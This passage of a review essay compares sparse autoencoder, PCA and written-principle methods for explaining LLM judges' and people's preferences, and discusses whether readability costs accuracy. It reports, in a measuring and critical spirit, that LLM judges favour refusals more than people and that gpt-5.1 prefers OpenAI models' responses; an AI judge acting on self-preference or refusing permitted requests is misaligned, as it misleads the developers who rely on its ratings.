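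PCA and the SAE on embedding differences can't leak labels in this way because they never use labels. The lasso could leak a little if it selected features using the test pairs' labels, but it can memorize far less by choosing 32 features from 128 than a network can with millions of weights.

High AUCs alone are not evidence of a leak. LLM judges may be more regular than people, and two judges agree on about 82% of pairs, so much about their choices is clearly predictable. The code would show which split the researchers used, but the paper doesn't link to any. Wedgwood and colleagues gave a talk on the work in April 2026 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference, and their conference abstract makes the same claims as the paper. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the five-way comparison.

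### What the readability and AUC columns measure

The AUC is computed from all 32 features, whether or not they are readable. For gpt-5.1, the SAE scores 0.61 with 18 readable features and 14 unreadable ones, while PCA scores 0.63 with 4 readable and 28 unreadable. Wedgwood and colleagues don't report the AUC of the readable features alone, which a reader needs in order to explain a judge's choices.

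Removing the unreadable features could change the comparison considerably. PCA would have only four features left, so its AUC would probably fall further than the SAE's. The effect on the supervised methods is harder to predict. A single readable feature could predict well by itself if it lay close to the direction that determines the network's score. For a judge with no readable supervised PCA features, the regression would have no inputs and the AUC would be 0.5.

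The readability test may also be unfair to the supervised methods, because the model that writes the descriptions receives the prompt and both responses, while the checker receives only the responses. Without the prompt, the checker can judge which response is more formal, but often not which one answers the user's question or whether a refusal was justified. Only the network receives the prompt during training, so its features may be more likely to depend on the prompt. An accurate description of such a feature could fail the test because the checker lacked the prompt. Repeating the test with the prompt included would show how many of the supervised features are really unreadable.

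A network with an AUC of 0.84 can imitate Claude's choices fairly well, including habits that people don't share, but it may not predict people's choices equally well.

### Features on which judges and people differed

Wedgwood and colleagues used the SAE's 18 readable features to compare the judges with the human annotators. Their measure, the Δ win-rate, is the change in a response's predicted chance of winning when a feature's activation goes from negative to positive, with the difference in length held constant. If the chance rises from 45% to 55%, the Δ win-rate is 10 percentage points.

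According to the paper's main text, this measure also holds the other features constant, but the appendix formula controls only for length. With that formula, two correlated features can each receive credit for the same effect.

One feature, "focuses on concrete structures, traditions, and measurable processes rather than flexibility or embracing uncertainty", was associated with winning for all three judges and with losing for people. Another tracked whether a response fulfilled an inappropriate or harmful request. Its Δ win-rate was about six points lower for gpt-5.1 and Claude than for people, consistent with earlier findings that LLM judges favour refusals more than people do.

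The researchers also used the harmful-request feature to examine self-preference. They found that gpt-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. The feature was active in about a quarter of the cases where gpt-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and the person didn't, and the researchers suggest that it explains part of the difference. This explanation makes sense only if the OpenAI response was usually the one that refused, which the researchers don't make clear. They also don't say how often the feature is active on other pairs. An average feature in this SAE is active on 12.5% of pairs, so a quarter could be less striking than it looks.

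In a further test on 10,418 pairs of Reddit comments, gpt-5.1 agreed with Reddit users' preferences only about 30% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Wedgwood and colleagues note the low agreement but don't explain why it is below chance. Reddit users may want something different from a comment, since Movva and colleagues found that they like informality and jokes, which annotators in some other datasets dislike. Swapping the labels by mistake could also explain the result, because it would turn 70% agreement, the figure on the main dataset, into 30%.

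The distinction affects the study's conclusions about specialized advice. The researchers report that people on the legal forum favoured replies that encouraged users to act themselves, while gpt-5.1 was more cautious. They also report that people on the academic forum preferred shorter, less formal comments. If one set of labels was reversed, the actual preferences in that set would be the opposite of those reported. Reading a few dozen pairs alongside their original Reddit scores would be enough to check this.

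## Predicting human preferences

Developers use LLM judges as a stand-in for people, so predicting people's own choices is the more important test of readable features. Movva and colleagues ran this test on seven preference datasets, using a separate 32-feature SAE for each, with about four features active per pair of responses. The SAE features predicted almost as well as a fine-tuned reward model on one dataset but little better than chance on another.

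### Seven records of choices

LMArena collects votes from users who compare two chatbots' answers. PRISM and Community Alignment asked annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM used answers from 21 language models, while Community Alignment had one model write four answers with deliberately diverse values. HH-RLHF combines two tasks, choosing the more helpful answer and choosing the less harmful one. The Reddit dataset compares comments by their upvotes. PKU-SafeRLHF concerns safety, and the last dataset is a mixture of preference data for training the Tulu 3 models.

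The researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers because text embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. From Reddit, they kept only pairs where the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. PRISM's annotators ranked four answers, and the researchers used only the best and the worst for prediction. The Reddit and PRISM rules remove close comparisons, which makes the remaining choices easier to predict.

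Across the seven datasets, 160 of the 224 features had descriptions that passed the readability test, and 98 of those 160 predicted people's choices after controlling for length. The share varied from 7 of 22 on LMArena to 29 of 31 on Community Alignment. Community Alignment is the largest dataset, so even small effects can reach significance there.

The researchers also trained a second SAE on HH-RLHF with a different random seed, then matched each feature to the one in the other SAE with the most similar description. The five matches they list are mostly close. For example, "refuses to provide insulting or harmful content" matched a feature about refusing harmful or offensive content. But every feature has some nearest match, and they report no overall similarity score, so this is only mild evidence that the features are stable.

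### Accuracy on five datasets

Movva and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B on each dataset and compared it with two logistic regressions, one on the SAE features and one on the embedding differences. They report the AUCs for five of the seven datasets. The last column shows the SAE features' gain over chance as a share of the reward model's gain.

| Dataset | SAE features | Embedding difference | Reward model | SAE share of gain |
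|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

The 67% is the average of the five percentages. Dividing the average gains instead (0.172 by 0.266) gives 65%, because doing so puts more weight on datasets where the reward model gains the most, such as HH-RLHF. By the paper's method, the SAE features achieved 84% of the embeddings' gain over chance.

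These shares are higher than the 42–50% that Wedgwood and colleagues' best unsupervised features achieved on LLM judges' choices, though that comparison used a different kind of supervised network. The shares also vary widely around their average. The high share on LMArena is partly due to a weak reward model, whose AUC of 0.716 was the lowest of the five.

As in the study of LLM judges, the regression used all 32 features, readable or not. It left out the difference in word count, which is easy to understand and could have improved the prediction.

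### Noisy labels limit every predictor

Because people disagree about which answer is better, no predictor can reach an AUC of 1. Suppose that in every pair, 75% of people prefer one answer, and the label comes from one person chosen at random. The best possible predictor always favours the majority's choice. It gives a high score to 75% of the positive examples and 25% of the negative ones, so its AUC is 0.75.

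A random positive then outscores a random negative 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of the time, and the two tie 37.5% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75. Even with complete information about the majority, the predictor's AUC is only halfway between chance (0.5) and perfect (1).

The limit also depends on how disagreement is spread across pairs. Suppose instead that the share of people who prefer A varies evenly from 0% to 100%. The best predictor would still be right on 75% of pairs, but its AUC would be 0.83, because it could rank the one-sided pairs above or below the divided ones. This may partly explain why the reward model did best on Reddit, where the labels combine many people's votes and exclude close calls.

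Movva and colleagues use the reward model's AUC to estimate the best achievable AUC, but it is only a lower bound. If the true limit averaged 0.85 instead of 0.766, the SAE features would achieve 49% of the possible gain. Measuring the limit would require several people to label the same pairs.

Increasing the reward model's size from 3 billion to 8 billion parameters barely improved its accuracy on Community Alignment, from 68.6% to 68.7%. This would be expected if both models were near the limit on accuracy, but both are Llama models trained on the same labels, so they may share other limitations.

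### Where the rest of the accuracy goes

The average AUC is 0.093 lower for the SAE features than for the reward model. About a third of this loss (0.030) comes from replacing the embedding difference with 32 features. The other two-thirds (0.063) is the gap between a linear model on embeddings and a fine-tuned network. A better SAE on the same embeddings would mainly reduce the 0.030 loss.

The accuracy lost from the reward model to the embeddings, and from the embeddings to the SAE features, varies by dataset. On PRISM, the SAE features predicted almost as well as the embeddings, so nearly all of the loss was at the first step. On Reddit, the two losses were about equal. HH-RLHF had the largest loss at both steps.

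Like the supervised network trained on LLM judges' choices, the reward model receives the prompt and can combine information nonlinearly. It also processes the full text instead of a 1,536-number summary. Movva and colleagues tested whether the prompt helped the linear model by embedding it together with each response, and found no consistent benefit. The AUC rose by 0.013 on PRISM, fell by 0.008 on Reddit and barely changed on average.

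They suggest that responses often show what the user asked for. For example, an answer that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" shows the user's budget. A nonlinear model might still gain more from the prompt. Even in a linear model, terms that combine the prompt and response embeddings closed about a fifth of the gap between the embeddings and the reward model on HH-RLHF.

The prompt is especially important in HH-RLHF because annotators had two different tasks. Those asked for the more helpful answer may reject a deflection that those asked for the less harmful answer would choose. A regression with a single coefficient for deflection averages these opposing preferences. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this conflict when written principles extracted from the helpful half of HH-RLHF didn't transfer well to the harmless half,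 or the reverse.

A feature that ignores the prompt can also mislead a reader. On Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centre or left. The examples suggest that annotators probably disliked these answers because they were irrelevant. When one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand clothes for the sake of the environment. The feature's description mentions only sustainability. A reward model trained on these labels might learn to penalize answers that mention sustainability, even where it is relevant.

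### Written principles

Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) skips numerical features and asks a language model why people chose as they did. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles and a language model uses it to judge answers. ICAI works backwards from the choices to the list:

1. A language model reads one pair at a time, with the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
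2. An embedding model groups similar principles, and the method keeps one per group.
3. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and votes for the first response, the second or neither.
4. The method drops principles that rarely apply or don't help, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keeps the top few.

An LLM judge then receives the list and predicts choices on new pairs. Findeis and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval, a dataset of general instructions, with 65 pairs for extracting principles and 65 for testing. GPT-4o did about as well with the principles as without them. The judge already shared most people's preferences, so this result doesn't show that the principles explain the choices.

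Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every label and extracted new principles. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed labels without a list of principles and 66% with one, so the principles contained information about the labels. However, reversing the choices GPT-4o made without a list would have scored higher, at about 73%. When the researchers replaced the testing and filtering steps with random selection, agreement fell to 41%.

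Findeis and colleagues also fine-tuned a small reward model on the same 65 pairs, and it did worse than ICAI. That comparison favours written principles, because this is very little data for training a network, while GPT-4o already encodes a lot about what people like. The researchers accept that a reward model trained on far more data might do better than ICAI, and they recommend a black-box model when accuracy is critical.

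Movva and colleagues compared ICAI with their SAE features on five datasets, using the top ten from each method on each dataset. In separate regressions that controlled for length, 43 of the 50 SAE features were significant, compared with 28 of the 50 ICAI principles. When they put both sets in one regression, 34 SAE features and 21 ICAI principles were significant. ICAI missed two of the strongest preferences on LMArena, one for answers that comply with unsafe requests and one for headings and lists. It tended to produce broader principles, such as answering directly and with specifics.

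ICAI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight of its principles stayed significant in the joint regression, compared with four SAE features. Since both methods contributed significant features, a researcher could use them together. The counts measure how many distinct patterns each method found, not how accurately it predicts choices.

### The judge's share of the accuracy

A list of principles doesn't specify what to do when two of them conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested how much the way of resolving conflicts matters. They applied the same principles using an LLM judge and several explicit rules. The simplest rule is a majority vote, in which each principle votes for A, B or neither. A priority vote follows the most accurate principle that applies. A decision tree checks one principle after another, and LightGBM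 combines many such trees.

They also developed ICAI+, which discards weak principles early and has a language model rewrite mediocre ones based on where they succeed and fail. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over three datasets (PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena) and six language models. The 95% confidence intervals extend two to three percentage points either way.

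| How the principles are combined | ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| LightGBM | 61.3 | 64.6 |
| Priority vote | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| Decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 |

With the original principles, the judge was almost four points more accurate than the majority vote and agreed with it on only 73% of pairs. Some of the judge's accuracy therefore came from its own criteria for good answers, which the list doesn't capture. With the improved principles, the difference was less than one point, so someone who uses ICAI+ can replace the judge with the majority vote, which anyone can check, and lose little accuracy.

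Clifford and colleagues give a mathematical reason why the decision tree did worse than the majority vote. A tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote among d principles, which for 29 principles is 16,384, far too many to read. A small tree has to rely on a few principles, which is a handicap if people weigh many minor considerations. LightGBM can represent more complicated combinations, but it only matched the majority vote. This suggests that the votes lack some of the information needed to predict people's choices, and that a more complicated rule for combining them would not supply it.

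The votes also depend on which model produces them. When two language models both judged that one of the original principles applied, they favoured the same response only 72% of the time, compared with 81% when a single model repeated the task. So even an explicit rule doesn't give fully reproducible predictions.

Clifford and colleagues didn't train a reward model for comparison. Without a list of principles, Wedgwood and colleagues' LLM judges matched people's choices on 68–70.5% of pairs, and Movva and colleagues' reward model was right on 68.6% of Community Alignment. These figures come from different data and in part from newer models, but they suggest that using the written principles lowers accuracy by a few percentage points.

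### Attributes chosen in advance

Other readable models use features that researchers write themselves. Go and colleagues' compositional preference models (2024) use a regression to weight 13 fixed features. PrefPalette (2025) predicts preferences from attributes specified beforehand. Mu and colleagues' rule-based rewards (2024) add up weighted yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains an apology".

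These models don't need their features described after the fact, and unlike an ICAI list, their weights specify how to combine the attributes. But few people would have thought to list sustainability in advance, and it had one of the four largest effects on Community Alignment.

### Principal components as reward models

PCA can also produce a reward model. Zhang and colleagues' SARM and Liu and colleagues' SparseRM take their directions from an SAE, but the Decomposed Reward Models in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) take them from PCA. For each of 550,000 response pairs, the researchers subtract the rejected response's hidden state from the chosen one's. Each principal component of these differences serves as a separate scoring rule, or "head".

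Luo and colleagues argue that the direction w that best predicts preferences resembles a principal component. When w · z is small, they approximate 1 − σ(w · z) as 1/2 + c(w · z). If the average of z is zero, training with a penalty λ on the size of w then stops when

cSw = 2λw,

where S is the covariance matrix. This looks like the equation for an eigenvector. But the slope of 1 − σ at zero is negative, so c is −1/4, and a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The only solution is w = 0. That makes sense, because centring has removed the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, which is what a linear model would mainly learn from.

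Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a pair turns their difference vector z into −z but leaves zzᵀ, the pair's contribution to the covariance matrix before centring, unchanged. PCA therefore captures how responses differ but almost nothing about which ones people chose.

The first component still predicted well. Using hidden states from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model, it scored 0.735 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 0.733 for a trained head. This is probably because Gemma had already learned from preference data, which may have made its reward direction the one with the most variance.

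Luo and colleagues adapt to a particular kind of preference by giving more weight to whichever of the first 100 components have a lower loss on a few labelled examples. They used 15 examples per category on RewardBench and five per category on RPR, a test with categories such as humour and scientific rigour. The table shows accuracy, with the better of two kinds of random heads as a control.

| Scoring method | RewardBench, Gemma 2B | RPR, Gemma 2B | RewardBench, Llama 8B | RPR, Llama 8B |
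|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained head | 0.733 | 0.714 | 0.871 | 0.844 |
| 100 random heads, adapted | 0.787 | 0.848 | 0.868 | 0.875 |
| 100 principal components, adapted | 0.814 | 0.900 | 0.885 | 0.931 |

The components beat the trained head, but they had labelled examples from each category, which the trained head lacked. On the Gemma model, adapted random heads achieved about 70% of that improvement. The experiment therefore shows mostly that adaptation helps, with a further benefit from PCA. It doesn't show that readable features can match a black box given the same information.

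It is also unclear how readable the components are. Luo and colleagues interpret components by their highest-scoring categories, and acknowledge that they didn't examine each one. The component with the highest accuracy on humour (0.964) also tied for the highest on user-friendliness. With more than 80 examples per category, a score that high can't be due to chance. But a component can separate funny answers from dull ones and still measure something broader, such as informality. In Movva and colleagues' tests, only about five of 32 principal components had a description that passed.

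### Votes against refusals on LMArena

On LMArena, refusing the user's request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in the dataset. Movva and colleagues read the response pairs with the highest activations and found that the refusals were usually appropriate, while the winning responses often contained sexual or harmful material. Avoiding sexual content lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. This effect remained when they removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so users' dislike of refusals doesn't fully explain it.

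The researchers then took the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal activations, reversed their labels and trained a new reward model. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would give 25%, so the original model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Scores on other subjects, including maths and following instructions, didn't change significantly. The researchers report no separate test of whether the new model had begun to favour refusals of harmless requests.

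Reversing the same labels also changed the ranking of chatbots. LMArena uses Elo scores, in which a lead of 50 points means an expected win rate of about 57%. Of 30 models, 16 gained or lost at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Recent models that ranked highly tended to lose points, which suggests to the researchers that these models refuse less often.

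A reward model's scores alone would not have revealed this pattern. But a language model might be better than the SAE at choosing which labels to reverse, because it could check whether each refusal was justified.

Readable features also show where datasets conflict. Movva and colleagues had a language model mark the same general features on 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. An informal tone helped a response on LMArena, but on PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any feature. Annotators in HH-RLHF preferred responses that deflected unethical requests, while LMArena showed the opposite pattern. Developers often mix such datasets, which gives the model contradictory labels for the same behaviour.

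### One formatting preference per annotator

Some of what looks like noise is stable disagreement between people. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate coefficient for each annotator. For feature j and annotator a, they assume that

βⱼ,ₐ ~ N(βⱼ, τⱼ²),

where βⱼ is the average effect and τⱼ measures how much annotators differ. The most divisive feature was writing in paragraphs instead of lists, with an average of −0.37 and a τ of 0.42. No other feature had a τ above 0.22. Zero lies 0.88 standard deviations above the average, so roughly one annotator in five prefers paragraphs, although most people favour lists. (The paper's estimate is 18%.)

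To personalize the predictions, the researchers first fitted one model to the less active half of the annotators. For each of the others, they adjusted only the coefficient for paragraphs, using one to 16 of that person's conversations. The prior kept the coefficient near the average until there was enough evidence to move it. With 16 conversations, the AUC on the person's remaining choices rose by up to 1.1%. When only a few conversations were available, choosing those whose responses differed most in format helped.

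The improvement is small compared with the gap of 0.082 between the SAE features and the reward model on this dataset. Movva and colleagues expect that black-box personalization could produce a larger improvement. But a black box might also learn a person's politics from the same conversations and start favouring answers that match their views. With named features, a developer can adapt the layout of answers to each person and keep the political coefficients the same for everyone. Adapting many features at once would require more choices per person than Community Alignment contains.

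## Whether readability must cost accuracy

In most of the comparisons so far, the most accurate predictor used features that few people could read. Some researchers think this is unavoidable, while others deny that readability generally reduces accuracy.

### Choosing from fewer predictors

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat readability as a restriction on which predictors a method may return. Let H be the set of all predictors it could return, H_I the subset that people judge readable, and R(h) the share of the whole population that predictor h gets wrong. Then

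min R(h) over H ≤ min R(h) over H_I,

because every predictor in H_I is also in H. This holds for any definition of "readable", and the same reasoning applies to AUC.

The inequality allows the loss in accuracy to be zero. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) notes that a trade-off arises only when none of the accurate models is readable.

Both sets must also use the same inputs. Suppose an embedding doesn't record sarcasm, but a language model can mark it by reading the review. A predictor that uses those marks is outside the set of predictors on the embedding and could beat all of them. This is how written hypotheses could improve on phrase counts for congressional speeches.

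### When less choice helps

Researchers train on a limited sample, so they rarely get the best predictor in either set. Dziugaite and colleagues split a trained predictor's error into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best predictor in the set, and estimation error is the extra error from having to choose with limited data. A restriction can't lower the approximation error, but it often lowers the estimation error because a smaller set offers fewer ways to overfit. In this invented example, the approximation error comes first in each sum:

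| Training examples | All predictors | Readable predictors only |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.24 + 0.03 = 0.27 |
| 50,000 | 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21 | 0.24 + 0.003 = 0.243 |

With 500 examples the readable predictor is more accurate, and with 50,000 it is less accurate. The order changes at about 1,500 examples.

The estimation errors in the table are inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, as in the standard upper bound, which is roughly proportional to √(d/m). Here m is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the set of predictors can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier, d is one more than the number of inputs, so the bound is about seven times as large for a 1,536-number embedding as for 32 features. The bound describes the worst case, and a ridge penalty can reduce the actual overfitting.

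Text experiments have shown little of this benefit. Kantamneni and colleagues found no meaningful advantage for SAE features, even with very little training data. Embeddings always predicted better than SAE features in Movva and colleagues' preference data.

The argument also applies to any small set of features, readable or not. A regression on 32 principal components has as few inputs as one on 32 SAE features. If readable features did beat the full embedding, researchers would have to compare them with an equally small unreadable set before crediting readability.

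Dziugaite and colleagues assume that the training sample doesn't affect which predictors count as readable. An SAE trained without labels nearly meets this assumption. A lasso that uses the labels to pick 32 of 128 features doesn't, because it chooses among about 10³⁰ possible sets and can overfit in doing so. Selecting the features on separate data would solve the problem.

### Readable rules that are hard to find

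A readable predictor may be as accurate as any other and still take too long to find. For example, annotators might follow a rule with three alternatives: A wins if it complies and is polite, or if it is funny, or if it cites sources. Dziugaite and colleagues discuss such rules, called 3-term DNF formulas. If a widely held assumption in computer science is true, no algorithm can reliably find an accurate rule of this form in reasonable time as the number of features grows, even when one fits the labels perfectly.

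The same rule can be written in a longer form as (complies or funny or sources) and (polite or funny or sources). A learner can treat every "or" of three conditions as a new feature, then drop each one that is false for some winning response. This is fast, but 32 yes-or-no features and their opposites give 64³ = 262,144 combinations. The remaining rule may predict well but be far too long to read.

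In this example, readability does not reduce accuracy in principle, but finding the short rule may take an impractical amount of computation. That is a worst-case result, and real problems can be easier. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) describes an algorithm called CORELS that took less than a minute to find the best short list of rules for predicting re-arrest in a Florida dataset.

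### A price for each level of readability

In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) find the model with the lowest error at each level of interpretability. Plotting these errors as a curve shows how much error a user must accept for a simpler model.

One of their examples predicts average test scores in Californian schools. A model that used only the share of pupils who qualified for a subsidized lunch had a mean squared error of 0.122, compared with 0.095 for the best linear model with all ten features. Adding district income, the share of pupils learning English and spending per pupil to the first model lowered its error to 0.097, so four features gave 93% of the improvement possible with ten.

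The curve depends on how researchers define interpretability. Bertsimas and colleagues imagine a person learning a model one coefficient at a time, and they add up the errors of all the intermediate models:

L(m) = γc(m₁) + γ²c(m₂) + … + γᴷc(m_K),

where c is the error after each step and m_K is the final model. A large γ favours models with few steps, while a small γ favours models whose early steps already predict well. In a toy example that predicts a child's age from height and weight, the best model gives weight a negative coefficient, because height already accounts for most of the growth. A reader who started with that coefficient would have a worse model than one with no features at all (an error of 4.74 compared with 2.04). Starting with height gives 1.13. The final model is the same, but the second order is easier to follow.

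Bertsimas and colleagues measure error on the data used to fit the model. The loss of accuracy they attribute to readability can therefore never be negative, and it leaves out any benefit from less overfitting. Their features also had names from the start.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of earlier arrests. She argues that neural networks and other complex models often do no better on such data than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

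Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. Fixing these problems improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models were sparse and had meaningful features. Rudin concludes that readability can raise accuracy when researchers use what they read to improve the data.

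Movva and colleagues did something similar when they reversed the LMArena labels that penalized refusals, which made their reward model more accurate on safety questions. But they measured that accuracy against a safety benchmark, so it doesn't show that the new model predicts LMArena's votes better.

Another of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. It requires more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. This comparison is weaker evidence against a trade-off than it seems, because COMPAS is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if published. Her report that standard machine learning methods predict re-arrest about as well as interpretable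 ones is more relevant.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes a similar result from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac. His models with 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on test data, and making them more complex didn't help.

Other results show a loss of accuracy. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an interpretable model that adds up one curve per variable. The interpretable model kept 96% of the black box's gain over chance. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, a review from 2021, argues that interpretable algorithms can't adequately model many real problems.

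*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey Rudin co-wrote, states that accuracy almost always trades against sparsity, especially in very small models, but finds no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The loss of accuracy from cutting thousands of text features to 20 in the congressional speeches is therefore compatible with her view.

### Many models with nearly the same error

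Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, try to explain why a simple model so often does as well as a complex one. They study the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose training error is close to the lowest available:

{f : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ}.

Here L̂ is the training error, f̂ is the model with the lowest training error and θ is the tolerance. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four people give different accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the models under consideration that belong to the set.

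Suppose that 1% of 100,000 models are accurate enough, and that the simple models are a random sample of 526 from the 100,000. Then the chance that at least one simple model is accurate enough is over 99%. If only 0.1% of the models are accurate enough, it takes about 5,200 simple models to get the same chance.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models aren't a random sample, so they give conditions under which a large Rashomon set must contain a simple model. The conditions are that small changes in a model's predictions cause only small changes in its error, and that every complex model has a simple one close to it.

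They also prove what follows if a simple model is nearly as good as the best complex one. Let the errors lie between 0 and 1, and let some simple model have a true error within γ of the best complex model's true error, L*. With n training examples, there is at least a 95% chance that the lowest training error among the simple models is at most

L* + γ + √(ln 20 / 2n).

With 5,000 examples, the last term is 0.017. If the set of simple models is also small enough to limit overfitting, the one with the lowest training error should do nearly as well on new examples.

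Nobody can check the main assumption directly, because it concerns errors on the whole population. Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect sign: if many different algorithms perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. They examined 52 public datasets, using decision trees of increasing depth or polynomials of increasing degree. In all 52, extra complexity eventually did little to reduce the training error, while the share of accurate models kept falling.

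### Text has no named columns

A simple model built on embeddings can be unreadable. A regression on ten of the 1,536 positions is simple in Semenova and colleagues' sense, but a reader couldn't interpret it. To cover readability, their argument would need the stronger condition that some accurate predictor is close to a function of a few features with accurate descriptions. Nobody has shown that this is true of preference data.

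Their indirect evidence differs between datasets. On LMArena, the SAE features predicted almost as well as the embeddings and the reward model, so a short readable model may do about as well as anything available. The similar scores are only a hint of this, though, since all the methods may be missing the same information. On HH-RLHF, the reward model did far better than both the SAE features and the embeddings, so its fuller inputs or its flexibility clearly mattered.

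Text can still become the kind of data Rudin has in mind. If a language model answers questions such as "Does the response refuse?" for every pair, the answers form a table with meaningful columns. Clifford and colleagues' results fit her claim at this stage, because with the improved principles, a flexible combination of decision trees did no better than a majority vote. If readability reduced accuracy in those data, most of the loss probably occurred when the answers became votes on principles, before any model combined the votes.

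This distinction explains much of the apparent conflict between Rudin's evidence and the results on text. Her examples start with columns such as age and income, which already hold much of the useful information. In preference studies, researchers have to construct the columns from text, which can lose information.

### Better topic models with less readable topics

In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested whether topic models that fit text better also give more readable results. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. Researchers usually judged these models by held-out likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to documents it wasn't trained on.

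They measured readability with a word-intrusion test. They showed people a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, a word improbable in that topic but probable in another. In a list such as "judge, court, goalkeeper, trial, jury, lawyer", the intruder is obvious. If the topic's words have little in common, people have to guess, with a one in six chance of being right.

The researchers fitted three kinds of topic model to articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia, with 50, 100 or 150 topics each. The correlated topic model, which accounts for topics that tend to occur together, generally had the best held-out likelihood, but people were generally worst at finding the intruders in its topics.

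Morstatter and Liu later argued that the test measures only how much the intruder stands out, not whether the other five words belong together. In their 2018 version, people pick two words. If the five real words fit together, people's second choices should be spread evenly among them. Both versions use only the most probable words, so they can't detect problems further down the list.

Held-out likelihood measures how well a model describes text, much as reconstruction error does for an SAE. Chang and colleagues therefore showed that a model can describe text better and have less readable topics. They did not test whether readable topics are worse at predicting an outcome such as a star rating.

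### Readability and steering in 90 sparse autoencoders

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, compare how readable SAEs are with how useful they are for steering a model's output. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity.

They measured readability with the SAEBench test of feature descriptions. To measure steering, they amplified one feature at a time while the model wrote a response. An LLM judge then rated whether the response contained the intended concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

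The researchers compared all 4,005 pairs of SAEs using Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of pairs in which the more readable SAE steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. τ was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419), so the more readable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs.

The association was strongest among the sparsest SAEs:

| Active features per token (approximate) | Kendall's τ |
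|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the first row's value differs clearly from zero. The six values average 0.17, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36. Some of the overall association may therefore arise because sparsity affects both scores.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, which improved steering. They report that the correlation between readability and usefulness vanished after this selection, with a τ of −0.069 and an interval from −0.202 to 0.067. However, this τ relates readability to the percentage improvement in the steering score, not to the score itself.

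Readability could remain associated with good steering after selection even though its correlation with the percentage improvement is near zero, because an SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage improvement. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.25 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The first improves by 150% and the second by 100%, but the second still steers better.

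Steering also differs from prediction. A feature may reliably indicate a refusal in a response, and so predict people's choices, even if amplifying it does little to make the model refuse. The study is a reason not to assume that readable features are useful for every purpose, but it doesn't measure how much readability reduces AUC.

### Separating a cost in principle from a cost of present methods

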